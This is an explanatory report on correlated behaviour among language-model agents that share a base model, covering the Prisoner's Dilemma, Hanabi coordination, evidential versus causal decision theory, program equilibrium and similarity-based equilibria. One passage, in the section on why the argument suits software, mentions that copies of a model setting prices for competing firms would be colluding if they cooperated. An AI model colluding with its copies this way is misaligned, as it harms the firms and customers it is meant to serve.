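# Shared base models and correlated behavior among interacting language-model agents

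## Agents that share a model and agents trained separately

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions. The program gives the model a description of the situation and carries out the action named in the model's reply, such as placing a bid or answering an email. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) lists consumer markets, automated bidding and finance among the places where AI systems already interact. Most prominent agents run on models from a handful of developers, so two agents negotiating on behalf of strangers may be running on the same model. Researchers disagree about how much sharing a model affects the way agents treat each other, and part of the disagreement is over what it means for their choices to be correlated.

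An agent's base model is the pretrained network it is built on, a large set of numerical weights that a developer has fitted to predict text. Agents with the same base model can still differ in later training, in their prompt (the written instructions they start from) and in their tools. A copy of an agent is another running instance of the same trained model; an exact copy also has the same prompt and tools. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Qwen or Gemma. An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to turn what it observes into an action.

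### How few models the agents run on

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the best public count. It documents 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. Most of them rely on three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The index's own wording, "almost all", is probably a little strong, because five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China, and Chinese developers generally run their own models. Among the other developers in the index, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do so. Nine of the 30 agents let the user choose among providers, while others tie the user to one (HubSpot's agent builder supports only OpenAI models).

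The index counts products, and nobody seems to have counted encounters between agents. If three model families split the market evenly and agents met at random, a third of meetings would be between agents from the same family. An uneven split would raise that share. The share of meetings between agents running the same version would be lower if agents from the same family ran different versions. The index also leaves out agents that do only one kind of job, and the mix of models among those agents could be different.

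### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the argument about copies concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. This section uses the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 3 points instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. But both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 points each. A game in which each player gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect is a social dilemma.

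The argument for defecting relies on comparing the two rows while holding the other player's column fixed. This is clearly reasonable when the other player is a stranger who decides separately, but people disagree about whether it is reasonable when the other player is a copy.

### Learners with networks of their own

Much of what AI researchers expect from artificial agents in social dilemmas comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, often a simple grid. Each learner usually has its own neural network with its own random starting weights, which it adjusts to make actions that brought more reward more likely. Because the other learners are also changing their behavior, each one faces an environment that keeps changing.

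*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known example. In its game Gathering, two players collect apples that reappear after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits take the rival out of play for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if they had learned where apples were scarce, and less if apples had been plentiful. The researchers then paired gentle policies with aggressive ones and arranged the average rewards in a two-by-two table like the one above. Most of the tables that met their conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

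In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey and earn more if both are near it at the capture. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both effects to larger networks being better able to learn difficult behaviors, such as aiming a beam at a moving rival or hunting together. Cooperation in these experiments therefore depends on what each agent has managed to learn as well as on the payoffs.

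Leibo and colleagues explicitly assume that each learner treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about how the other learns. This assumption is important for the question of copies. Two such learners may end up behaving alike because they trained under similar conditions, but neither can use that likeness when it chooses.

Agents that each adjust only their own weights often settle into mutual defection, but they don't have to. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Agents that played only against another learner ended up defecting. When half of each agent's games were against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, and the agent had to work out from play whom it was facing, the learners came to cooperate with each other. The usual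 prediction of defection therefore depends on how the agents are trained, even without considering shared models.

### Shared parameters and the Hanabi problem

Developers often speed up learning by training one network to control every player, rather than a separate network for each. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes this technique, called parameter sharing, as standard. One of its two main systems adds an identifying number to each player's input so that the players can still specialize. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself, while in cross-play it plays with different models or with agents from separate training runs.

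In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, agents did far better with copies of themselves than with agents trained separately. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints, so a team does well only if it agrees on what the hints mean. Bard and colleagues took ten agents that had learned in separate runs of one algorithm. In two-player games, each scored 20 or more with itself. When the agents were paired with one another, their scores fell to between 0 and 5, according to the summary in *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019). The agents had learned different meanings for the hints. One named a color to mean that its partner could discard a certain card, while another used color hints to point at a card worth playing. The scoring rules widened the gap, because a team that lost all its lives got zero however many cards it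 had already placed.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the failure with a much simpler game. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on some lever worth 1 point, since its partner in training always picks the same one. An agent from another run has probably settled on a different lever, in which case the pair scores nothing. Self-play gives the two agents no common way to choose among equally good options. If both pick at random among the nine, their expected score is 0.11 points, so strangers do far better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

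Separately trained agents sometimes learn similar strategies. In the Hanabi study, a second algorithm, Rainbow, arrived at nearly the same strategy in every run. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) similarly reports that five separately trained Rainbow agents scored about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Bard and colleagues guess that Rainbow's very short memory left it few strategies to find, and that its runs in effect began learning from the same point.

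Mixed teams of language models also appear to avoid the worst coordination failures. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had language models play Hanabi directly. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok player and the rest o4-mini scored in between. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

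Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They asked models to write game-playing programs that would work with unknown partners. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 points with themselves and minus 81 with agents from other training runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 with themselves and 172 with programs it wrote in other sessions. The programs also worked well with those written by models from other families, although in Hanabi they trailed the strongest specialized methods.

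Agents from different model families also succeed at these games, which is evidence against attributing the success to a shared model. Overlapping training text, or skill at guessing what a sensible partner would do, could explain it just as well. The players in all of these games also have the same interests. When interests conflict, agents that interpret each other's hints correctly may still defect if they gain by it.

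### What language-model agents share, and what separates them

Two reinforcement learners from separate runs typically have an algorithm and a training environment in common, and little else. Language-model agents can overlap at several levels:

- The text on which the developer pretrained the model. Models from rival companies overlap here too.
- The weights, when both agents run the same model.
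- Later training, such as the stage at which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions. Two agents can start from one base model and part ways here.
- The scaffold, meaning the code around the model that manages its prompts, tools and memory.
- The prompt itself.

Two agents are exact copies only if nearly everything on this list matches. Kundu and colleagues add quantization, which rounds a model's weights to reduce the computing resources it needs, and they judge that an agent will rarely meet an exact copy of itself in practice.

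Agents that share a model do not necessarily share a policy in practice, because their behavior also depends on the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues found that o4-mini, when given a short prompt, discarded cards only when it had run out of hints. The same model, with the same weights, discarded more freely once the prompt included strategy advice and a worked-out list of what each card could be.

Even agents with the same model and scaffold usually act for different principals, the people or firms they represent. They may also have different roles, private information and memories. Suppose two copies negotiate the price of a used car, one for the buyer and one for the seller. Only the seller's agent knows the lowest price the seller will accept. The copies share a policy but are in different situations, so what one does as a seller may reveal little about what the other will do as a buyer. Their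 memories can also diverge over time. In one of the Hanabi set-ups, each player kept its own notes from turn to turn, and two instances of one model could end up with different beliefs about the same hand. The Prisoner's Dilemma is close to the best case for treating copies as alike, because both sides face the same choice with the same information.

### Two things called correlation

Suppose two copies of a model play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with the same prompt, and the model cooperates with probability *p*. Each copy samples its answer separately, so with the weights and prompt fixed, the two choices are statistically independent and both copies cooperate with probability *p* × *p*. Someone who already knows *p* learns nothing about the second choice by seeing the first.

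Now suppose that *p* is unknown. A user thinks it equally likely that the model cooperates 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time, and so expects either copy to cooperate with probability 0.5. If the first copy cooperates, the probability of the 90 percent hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the probability that the second copy will cooperate rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the first copy defects, the probability that the second will cooperate falls to 0.18. The user's estimate changes without any communication between the copies, because the first copy's action is evidence about the policy they share.

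This second sense is the one that matters for the debate, and it depends on what the user believes about the policy. The covariance between the two answers equals the variance of *p* in the user's beliefs (0.16 in the example), so it shrinks towards zero as testing reduces the user's uncertainty about *p*. High agreement doesn't prove that two agents are correlated in this sense, because two unrelated agents that each defect 95 percent of the time will match in about 90 percent of games.

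*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) models agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. These agents do not fully know their own policies, so an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. The paper measures similarity as mutual information between policies, roughly how much knowing one policy reduces uncertainty about the other. The sources of similarity it names include a shared base model and independent discovery of the same solution. The theory concerns idealized agents, and it leaves open whether deployed language models have this kind of uncertainty about themselves or would act on it if they did.

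There are three main views of what this correlation means for agents that share a model. The first is that similar agents can rationally cooperate, because each should follow evidential decision theory and choose the action that would be the best news about what the other does. Causal decision theorists reply that an agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's choice, so defecting still scores one point more and we should expect agents to defect. The third view is that shared models matter mainly because agents that run on them fail at the same time and in the same way. Staufer and colleagues similarly warn that an outage or a safety regression in one model family could become a single point of failure for many agents.

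## The case that similar agents can rationally cooperate

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The copy has the same prompt and will probably reason the same way, so the two agents will probably choose the same action. In effect, the agent is choosing between mutual cooperation, which gives it 2 points, and mutual defection, which gives it 1, so it does better by cooperating. Philosophers call this game the twin Prisoner's Dilemma and were debating it long before agents could be copied easily.

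### Prediction by replica

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) connects the game to a puzzle about prediction. In Lewis's version, each of two prisoners can take a thousand dollars from a transparent box or leave it. Leaving the money gives the other prisoner a million dollars. Each prisoner is a thousand dollars better off taking the money whatever the other does, but both are far better off if both leave it than if both take it.

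In Newcomb's problem, a single player can take a thousand dollars or leave it. The player also receives a million if and only if some process has predicted that the player will leave the thousand. Nothing the player does can affect the prediction. Lewis pointed out that one way to predict what people will do is to put replicas of them in the same predicament and watch. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner's partner is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the partner's choice serves as the prediction. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has disputed that the two problems are the same, while *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defends Lewis's view.

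Evidential decision theory values an action by the average payoff the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. People who leave the thousand usually get the million, so the theory recommends leaving it. Agents that cooperate with their twins usually find that their twins cooperate too, so it also recommends cooperating.

The replica doesn't have to be a good one. Lewis averages the probability that the partner will match the agent if the agent takes the thousand and the probability that the partner will match if the agent leaves it. Leaving the thousand has the higher expected value when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005, so a partner who matches the agent only slightly more often than chance would be similar enough.

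Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand however alike the partners are, because taking it has no effect on the partner. Causal decision theorists make the same objection to cooperating with a copy. Leslie (1991) accepts the argument for cooperation and thinks Lewis's own points support it more than Lewis admitted. Leslie imagines having an exact double in the other half of the universe. To get a bird killed over there, Leslie only has to throw a stone at a bird over here, because the double is bound to throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw and argues that, although it isn't causation, it is just as good for getting the bird killed.

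### Superrationality

In June 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a test of whether clever people would see the argument for themselves. He sent twenty friends a letter asking each to make a single choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as their move in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen (Hofstadter 1985, *Metamagical Themas*). Two cooperators would earn $3 each from their game and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector would earn $5 and leave the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

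Hofstadter expected the friends to reason that if reasoning alone settles what to do, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, just as two children dividing 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. So either all rational players will cooperate or all will defect, and a player who realizes this only has to ask which result is better. Hofstadter called players superrational if they recognize that the dilemma is symmetric and that the others are equally able to recognize it.

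Most of the friends disagreed. Of the first seven whose answers Hofstadter reports, five defected, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. One defector said he had lost sleep over the choice but couldn't justify cooperating, because his choice wouldn't affect anybody else.

Their answers are a problem for the argument as applied to people, because it works only if the other players will follow it. A player who had known these seven would have had good reason to expect defection. Hofstadter attributes the differences between people to the unique associations each brings to the wording of the letter.

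Hofstadter never turned superrationality into a full theory. In a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, Demski infers one principle from the examples, that players in symmetric games should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy. Evidential decision theory is more general because it replaces the certainty that everyone will choose alike with a probability and doesn't require the players to be rational. Lewis observed that two partners can also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. Two copies of a language model with the same odd habit would be alike in this way.

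### Why the argument suits software better than people

Few people will ever meet a near-replica of themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that software, by contrast, is commonly copied. Different users may each start a copy of the same agent to act for them, and those copies may then meet. An agent may also meet one that is not an exact copy but was trained with the same algorithm on the same or similar data.

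Copying also removes much of what divided Hofstadter's friends. Two instances of one model interpret the same prompt with the same weights, so its wording is likely to set off the same associations in both. There is also better evidence that they are alike, because a developer or hosting company can check whether two agents run on the same weights, while a person can only guess how a stranger thinks. These points are all weaker for agents with different prompts or roles, such as the buyer's and seller's agents in the used-car example.

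Conitzer and Oesterheld treat the choice between evidential and causal decision theory as unsettled, and they say the philosophical literature is of little help to anyone trying to build an agent that cooperates with its copies. They cite work showing that a common learning method, in which a program keeps estimates of each action's payoff and favors the actions with higher estimates, leads to behavior closer to causal decision theory. So an agent with many copies won't necessarily act on the argument for cooperating with them. Outsiders wouldn't always want it to, because copies that set prices for competing firms would be colluding if they cooperated.

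### How similar is similar enough

Most pairs of agents are not exact copies, so the argument needs a way of dealing with partial similarity. Let *c* be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and *d* the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. With this report's payoffs, evidential decision theory assigns these values:

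- Cooperating: 2 × *c* + 0 × (1 − *c*) = 2*c*
- Defecting: 3 × *d* + 1 × (1 − *d*) = 1 + 2*d*

Cooperating is better when 2*c* > 1 + 2*d*, or equivalently when *c* − *d* > 0.5. The other player's chance of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects, so a high chance in both cases is not enough.

The earlier example of two copies whose shared policy cooperates either 90 or 10 percent of the time passes this test. If the agent is as unsure about the policy as the user was, *c* is 0.82 and *d* is 0.18, so cooperating is worth 1.64 points and defecting 1.36. If the policy instead cooperated either 80 or 20 percent of the time, *c* would be 0.68 and *d* would be 0.32, so cooperating would be worth 1.36 points and defecting 1.64. Evidential decision theory can therefore favor defecting even against an exact copy, if the copies' choices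 are random enough.

In practice an agent is more likely to be told something like "the other agent is 60 percent similar to you", which does not determine *c* and *d*. Kundu and colleagues ran into this problem while writing prompts for an experiment. Language models that were told only their percentage similarity to an opponent interpreted the figure in at least three ways: as a vague likeness in style or values, as the chance that the two answers were correlated, or as the chance that both agents were sampling from the same distribution. The researchers rewrote the prompt to say that the figure described how alike the two agents reason and reach conclusions when facing the same problem. The new wording still allows two readings, which lead to different thresholds.

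One reading is that the other player matches the agent's action with probability *p*, whichever action the agent takes. Then *c* = *p* and *d* = 1 − *p*. The condition becomes *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.5, or *p* > 0.75.

The alternative is that the other player follows the agent into cooperation with probability *b* and otherwise defects. A player who defects then always meets defection, so *c* = *b* and *d* = 0, and cooperating pays when *b* > 0.5. A score of 60 percent falls between the two thresholds, and the readings give opposite advice:

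| Agent's action | Other matches with probability 0.6 | Other follows into cooperation with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Defect** | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The value of cooperating is the same in both columns, but the expected payoff from defecting differs. If 60 percent is a matching rate, a defector still meets a cooperator 40 percent of the time and collects 3 points.

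Lewis's formula gives both thresholds. In this report's game, defecting adds 1 point to a player's own score and the other player's cooperation adds 2, so *r* is 1/2 and the average reliability must exceed 0.75. Under the "matching" reading, the average is *p*, so *p* must exceed 0.75. Under the "following" reading, the other player matches a cooperator with probability *b* and a defector with certainty, so the average is (1 + *b*)/2, which exceeds 0.75 when *b* exceeds 0.5.

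The threshold for *b* stays the same if the other player cooperates with some fixed probability *q* when it isn't following. This adds (1 − *b*) × *q* to both *c* and *d*, so the difference between them is still *b*. By contrast, a matching rate of *p* corresponds to a difference of only 2*p* − 1. Agents that match 60 percent of the time are therefore equivalent to agents that follow each other 20 percent of the time and otherwise toss a coin. Measuring how often two agents give the same answer and treating the result as *b* overstates the case for cooperating.

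Language models use both formulas in the reasoning that Kundu and colleagues reproduce. Claude Haiku 4.5, told that the other agent was 80 percent similar, calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, as the matching reading implies. In the same game, Gemini 3 Flash used the other formula and calculated a similarity threshold of 50 percent for cooperating.

Both thresholds fall as cooperation becomes more valuable. If mutual cooperation is worth 5 to each player, mutual defection 1, and defecting alone 6, the following threshold is 20 percent and the matching threshold is 60 percent. In Lewis's game, where the other player's cooperation is worth a thousand times what a player gains by defecting, the following threshold would be 0.1 percent.

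### Programs that read each other's code

The arguments so far are from the point of view of an agent that has to decide whether its choice is evidence about the other's. Another approach starts with the principals, who choose which agents to send. Each agent can observe something about the other before it acts. Computer scientists and economists first studied the case in which the agents observe everything about each other.

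Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If each fund places no value on cleaning the other's streets, the payoffs per dollar are those of this report's Prisoner's Dilemma with 2 points added to each. Both funds then clean their own streets, although both would prefer that all the money went to fighting global warming.

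Now suppose that each fund submits a computer program to make the decision, and each program can read the other's source code. This creates a new game, in which the moves are programs. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both funds submit this program, both cooperate. If either fund switched to a different program, the other fund's program would defect, so neither fund can gain by switching and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

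It is also fragile, because a difference of one character between the programs is enough to prevent cooperation, and two funds with different goals would probably need different code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe more robust alternatives, including programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate. A simpler program cooperates immediately with a small probability, such as 1 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Without that 1 percent chance, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

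Program equilibrium needs no evidential reasoning. A fund's choice of program affects what the other program reads, which causes it to act differently, so a causal decision theorist could submit the conditional program. But each side must be able to verify the other's code, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, list reasons to doubt that this will work for machine learning. They say that full transparency is rare, and that it allows many equilibria, which in some games include ones much worse for the players than the Nash equilibria of the original game. It would also require a neural network to take as input another network at least as large as itself.

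### Cooperation from a single number

Oesterheld and colleagues study a setting in which each principal submits a policy that observes a single number instead of the other policy's source code. The number is a noisy measure of how differently the two policies make the present decision, and each policy chooses its action based on it. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies come from the same code base.

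The simplest policies cooperate if the observed difference is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise. The observed difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds, plus some noise. Suppose each agent's noise is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and both principals choose a threshold of 1. The gap is then zero, so the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both agents always cooperate.

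Neither principal gains by changing its agent's threshold. Suppose one lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.9. This creates a gap of 0.1, which is added to what both agents observe. The changed agent now cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 percent of the time. The other agent, whose threshold is still 1, defects 10 percent of the time. With this report's payoffs, the first principal gains 1 point in 20 percent of games by defecting and loses 2 points in 10 percent of games because the other agent defects, so it breaks even. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 points and lone defection 4, the change would leave it worse off.

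The example barely works at this report's payoffs, and it depends on the shape of the noise. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the noise instead follows a bell curve, which has a single peak, both principals choose the same threshold in equilibrium, at or below the peak. The agents then cooperate no more than half the time. Even when a similarity signal of this kind makes cooperation possible, there are always equilibria in which both principals choose thresholds so low that their agents defect against everyone, including copies.

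The paper's two main theorems are more general:

- For any outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The number therefore permits every cooperative outcome that reading the full source code would permit.
- With a reasonable measure, the best equilibrium pays both players equally. This holds for symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each score, as in this report's Prisoner's Dilemma.

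The second theorem is needed because the first allows strange results. With a contrived measure, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperated only two-thirds of the time, giving them average scores of 1.33 and 2.33. Roughly, a measure is reasonable if it is the same for both players, never places a different policy closer to an agent than the agent's own copy, and provides little information once the difference is large. Under such a measure, a principal who was earning less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

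Oesterheld and colleagues used small neural networks to test whether agents would actually learn to cooperate in this way. They made the Prisoner's Dilemma harder by replacing the two actions with a range of mathematical functions, and scored each player by how close its function came to one that stood for cooperating and another that stood for defecting. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The two networks took turns adjusting to do as well as possible against the other's current policy.

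Networks that started from random weights generally ended up defecting, with an average score of about −5.3 over 26 runs. The researchers then added pretraining in which each network practiced against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks, and learned to cooperate with the copy and defect against the random networks. With pretraining, 26 of 28 runs settled into partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.8.

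Oesterheld and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of getting cooperation started. Cooperating only with similar policies is the best response to a policy that does the same, but defecting is better against a policy that doesn't, so neither network has a reason to start cooperating first. Even the pretrained networks cooperated less once they began training against each other. These networks were also not copies, since each began from its own random weights. They shared a pretraining method designed to produce cooperation with copies, and a language model is unlikely to have gone through anything similar by accident.

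### Between Nash equilibrium and exact copies

Kundu and colleagues return to the agent's point of view and give partial similarity a precise role. Their theory covers symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs, and it considers only outcomes in which everyone uses the same strategy *s*, which may be random. An agent thinking of switching to another strategy *s′* assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability *b* and will otherwise keep to *s*. If no switch looks profitable on that assumption, *s* is a *b*-similarity equilibrium. In symbols, for every alternative *s′*,

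*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *b s′* + (1 − *b*) *s*),

where *u* is the agent's expected payoff, its own strategy comes first, and the mixture on the right means that the other player uses *s′* with probability *b* and *s* otherwise.

When *b* is 0, the other player never joins in, and the condition is the ordinary one for a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the other player always joins in, and the agent compares only outcomes where both do the same thing. The equilibrium is then whichever shared strategy gives the highest payoff, as Hofstadter wanted. For values in between, Kundu and colleagues prove that in a two-player game an equilibrium falls short of the best shared strategy by at most (1 − *b*) times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. They also extend the definition to games with more players.

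In the Prisoner's Dilemma the calculation is short. Suppose that both players currently cooperate with probability *x* and the agent considers cooperating with probability *y* instead. Its expected payoff would be

1 + 2(1 − *b*)*x* + (2*b* − 1)*y*.

Only the last term depends on *y*. If *b* is above 0.5, the agent wants *y* to be as large as possible, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium; if *b* is below 0.5, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. This is the threshold from the following reading, and here passing it also rules out mutual defection. In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, mutual defection is always an equilibrium, because a principal who submits a more cooperative policy can't get the other to do the same, whereas an agent reasoning with *b* above 0.5 thinks the other will probably match its change.

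Similarity can also help when a game already has several equilibria. In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 5 points each if they hunt stag together, a hunter who hunts hare gets 3, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium, but once *b* exceeds 0.6, both hunting stag is the only *b*-similarity equilibrium.

Some games have no *b*-similarity equilibrium, although every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues construct a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players always choose rock, an agent with *b* below 1 prefers to switch to paper. Either the other player switches too and they still tie for 1 point, or it stays with rock and the agent wins 2. If both choose at random, they average only 1/3 of a point, and an agent with *b* above 0 prefers to settle on one action, because the other player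 may settle on the same one and guarantee a tie. The proof extends this to every possible mixture, so the game has no equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1.

The Traveler's Dilemma, a more familiar game, has a smaller gap. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. At a price of 2, an agent expects 5*b* from jumping to 5, which is more than its current 2 when *b* is above 0.4. At any higher price, it expects to gain by undercutting the other by 1 when *b* is below 0.5. When *b* is between 0.4 and 0.5, both sellers therefore have reason to raise a price of 2 and to lower any higher price.

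The absence of an equilibrium limits what the theory can predict in such games, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Kundu and colleagues prove that every symmetric game with two players and two actions has a *b*-similarity equilibrium. They acknowledge that the concept depends on some degree of evidential reasoning. A causal decision theorist who sees *b* as a mere correlation will defect at any value of *b*. They therefore offer the concept mainly as a description of how language models behave, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would follow it.

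### Agents that predict their own actions

In both of these theories someone has to supply a number. Meulemans and colleagues ask how an agent could form beliefs about similarity from its own experience, and their embedded Bayesian agent differs from a standard one in what its hypotheses are about. A standard Bayesian agent holds beliefs about possible environments and treats its own policy as something outside them. An embedded agent holds beliefs about possible universes, each of which includes the agent itself. It works in three steps:

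1. It begins with a probability for each possible universe. Every universe specifies how the environment behaves, how the other agents behave, and how this agent behaves.
2. As it goes along, it updates those probabilities on everything that happens, including its own actions.
3. To choose, it asks what would probably follow if it turned out to take each action, and takes the one with the best expected result.

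For the copies with an uncertain policy, the 90 percent policy and the 10 percent policy would belong to two different universes. When the agent considers cooperating, it assigns a higher probability to the universe with the 90 percent policy, and so to the other copy cooperating, without needing to be told how similar the two copies are.

This is evidential decision theory, and Meulemans and colleagues defend it as the rational way to reason for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. They also argue that such an agent would naturally believe that other agents are similar to it. Suppose the agent favors simpler universes, as scientists favor simpler theories. A universe with two copies of one agent is simpler than a universe with two unrelated agents, because it needs only one description and an instruction to use it twice, so the agent gives it a higher initial probability. Meulemans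 and colleagues prove that an agent which weights all computable universes by simplicity will always begin with some correlation between its own policy and the rest of the world. The proof doesn't show that the correlation is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

The researchers derive two kinds of equilibrium from these beliefs. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is best given how similar the agents really are. The main theorem is that embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to playing a subjective embedded equilibrium if they satisfy a condition called a grain of truth.

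An agent has a grain of truth if the universe it lives in is among those it considers possible. Its predictions then converge on what really happens. This condition is hard to meet when agents model each other, because each agent's hypotheses must include a universe containing the other, whose hypotheses must include a universe containing the first, and so on without end. An agent that could only represent things simpler than itself would leave out its own copy. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the same device. No real computer could run an agent that uses one, so the agent serves as an ideal for comparison.

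Convergence is limited because an agent learns only from what happens. An agent that always defects never sees what a similar agent would do in a game where the first agent cooperated. Its beliefs about that case could stay wrong indefinitely and sustain mutual defection. An agent that had worked out which of the two universes it was in could also lose its motive to cooperate, since it would learn nothing about the other copy from its own next choice.

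This theory requires less symmetry than the others. The agents don't need to have the same options or payoffs, and their similarity doesn't have to be expressed as a single score. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could make use of whatever their policies have in common. But the theory gives no simple threshold, because the result depends on which universes the agent considers and how it weights them.

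Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as a theoretical model of systems based on language models, which also learn to predict observations and actions in one stream. They acknowledge that developers usually depart from this model by taking the pretrained predictor only as a starting point and then training it by rewarding actions that worked in the past, so the finished agent may not choose its actions by predicting itself. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, a follow-up by Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), applies the framework directly to language-model agents. These agents receive no similarity score and have to infer how alike they are from records of earlier games against each other or against the same scripted characters.

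## The case that copies should still be expected to defect

Causal decision theorists say that an agent should defect against its copy, because its choice cannot change the copy's. Joyce (2016) makes this point in *Causal decision theory*, telling a prisoner whose partner is called Twin, "What you do won't affect what Twin does."

### Dominance and causation

Comparing two options while holding everything else fixed is called dominance reasoning, and it sometimes gives absurd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying is wasted effort whether the student is going to pass or fail, so it seems better not to study. This reasoning ignores that studying makes passing more likely. Causal decision theorists conclude that dominance reasoning is safe only when the act does not influence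 what is held fixed. Two isolated copies meet this condition because neither can affect the other.

The theory therefore uses a single probability *q* that the copy cooperates, and uses it for both options:

- Cooperating: 2 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 2*q*
- Defecting: 3 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating for every value of *q*. Evidential decision theorists replace *q* with two different probabilities, *c* and *d*. Causal and evidential decision theorists can therefore agree on how likely the copies are to match and still disagree about what to do.

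The obvious objection is that agents who cooperate with their copies end up better off than agents who defect. Causal decision theorists reply that some situations reward irrational choices. An agent that cooperated and got 2 points would have got 3 by defecting, since its copy was going to cooperate anyway. They hold that this is true even if the copies are certain to make the same choice.

They can concede, however, that it may be rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate before such a situation arises, even though cooperating is irrational when the time comes. For language models, the developer can best do this. Training a model affects all its copies, so a developer who wanted its users to do well against each other could have a purely causal reason to train the model to cooperate with itself. A user who writes the prompt for one agent cannot influence the other agent this way, and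 would gain a point by telling their own agent to defect.

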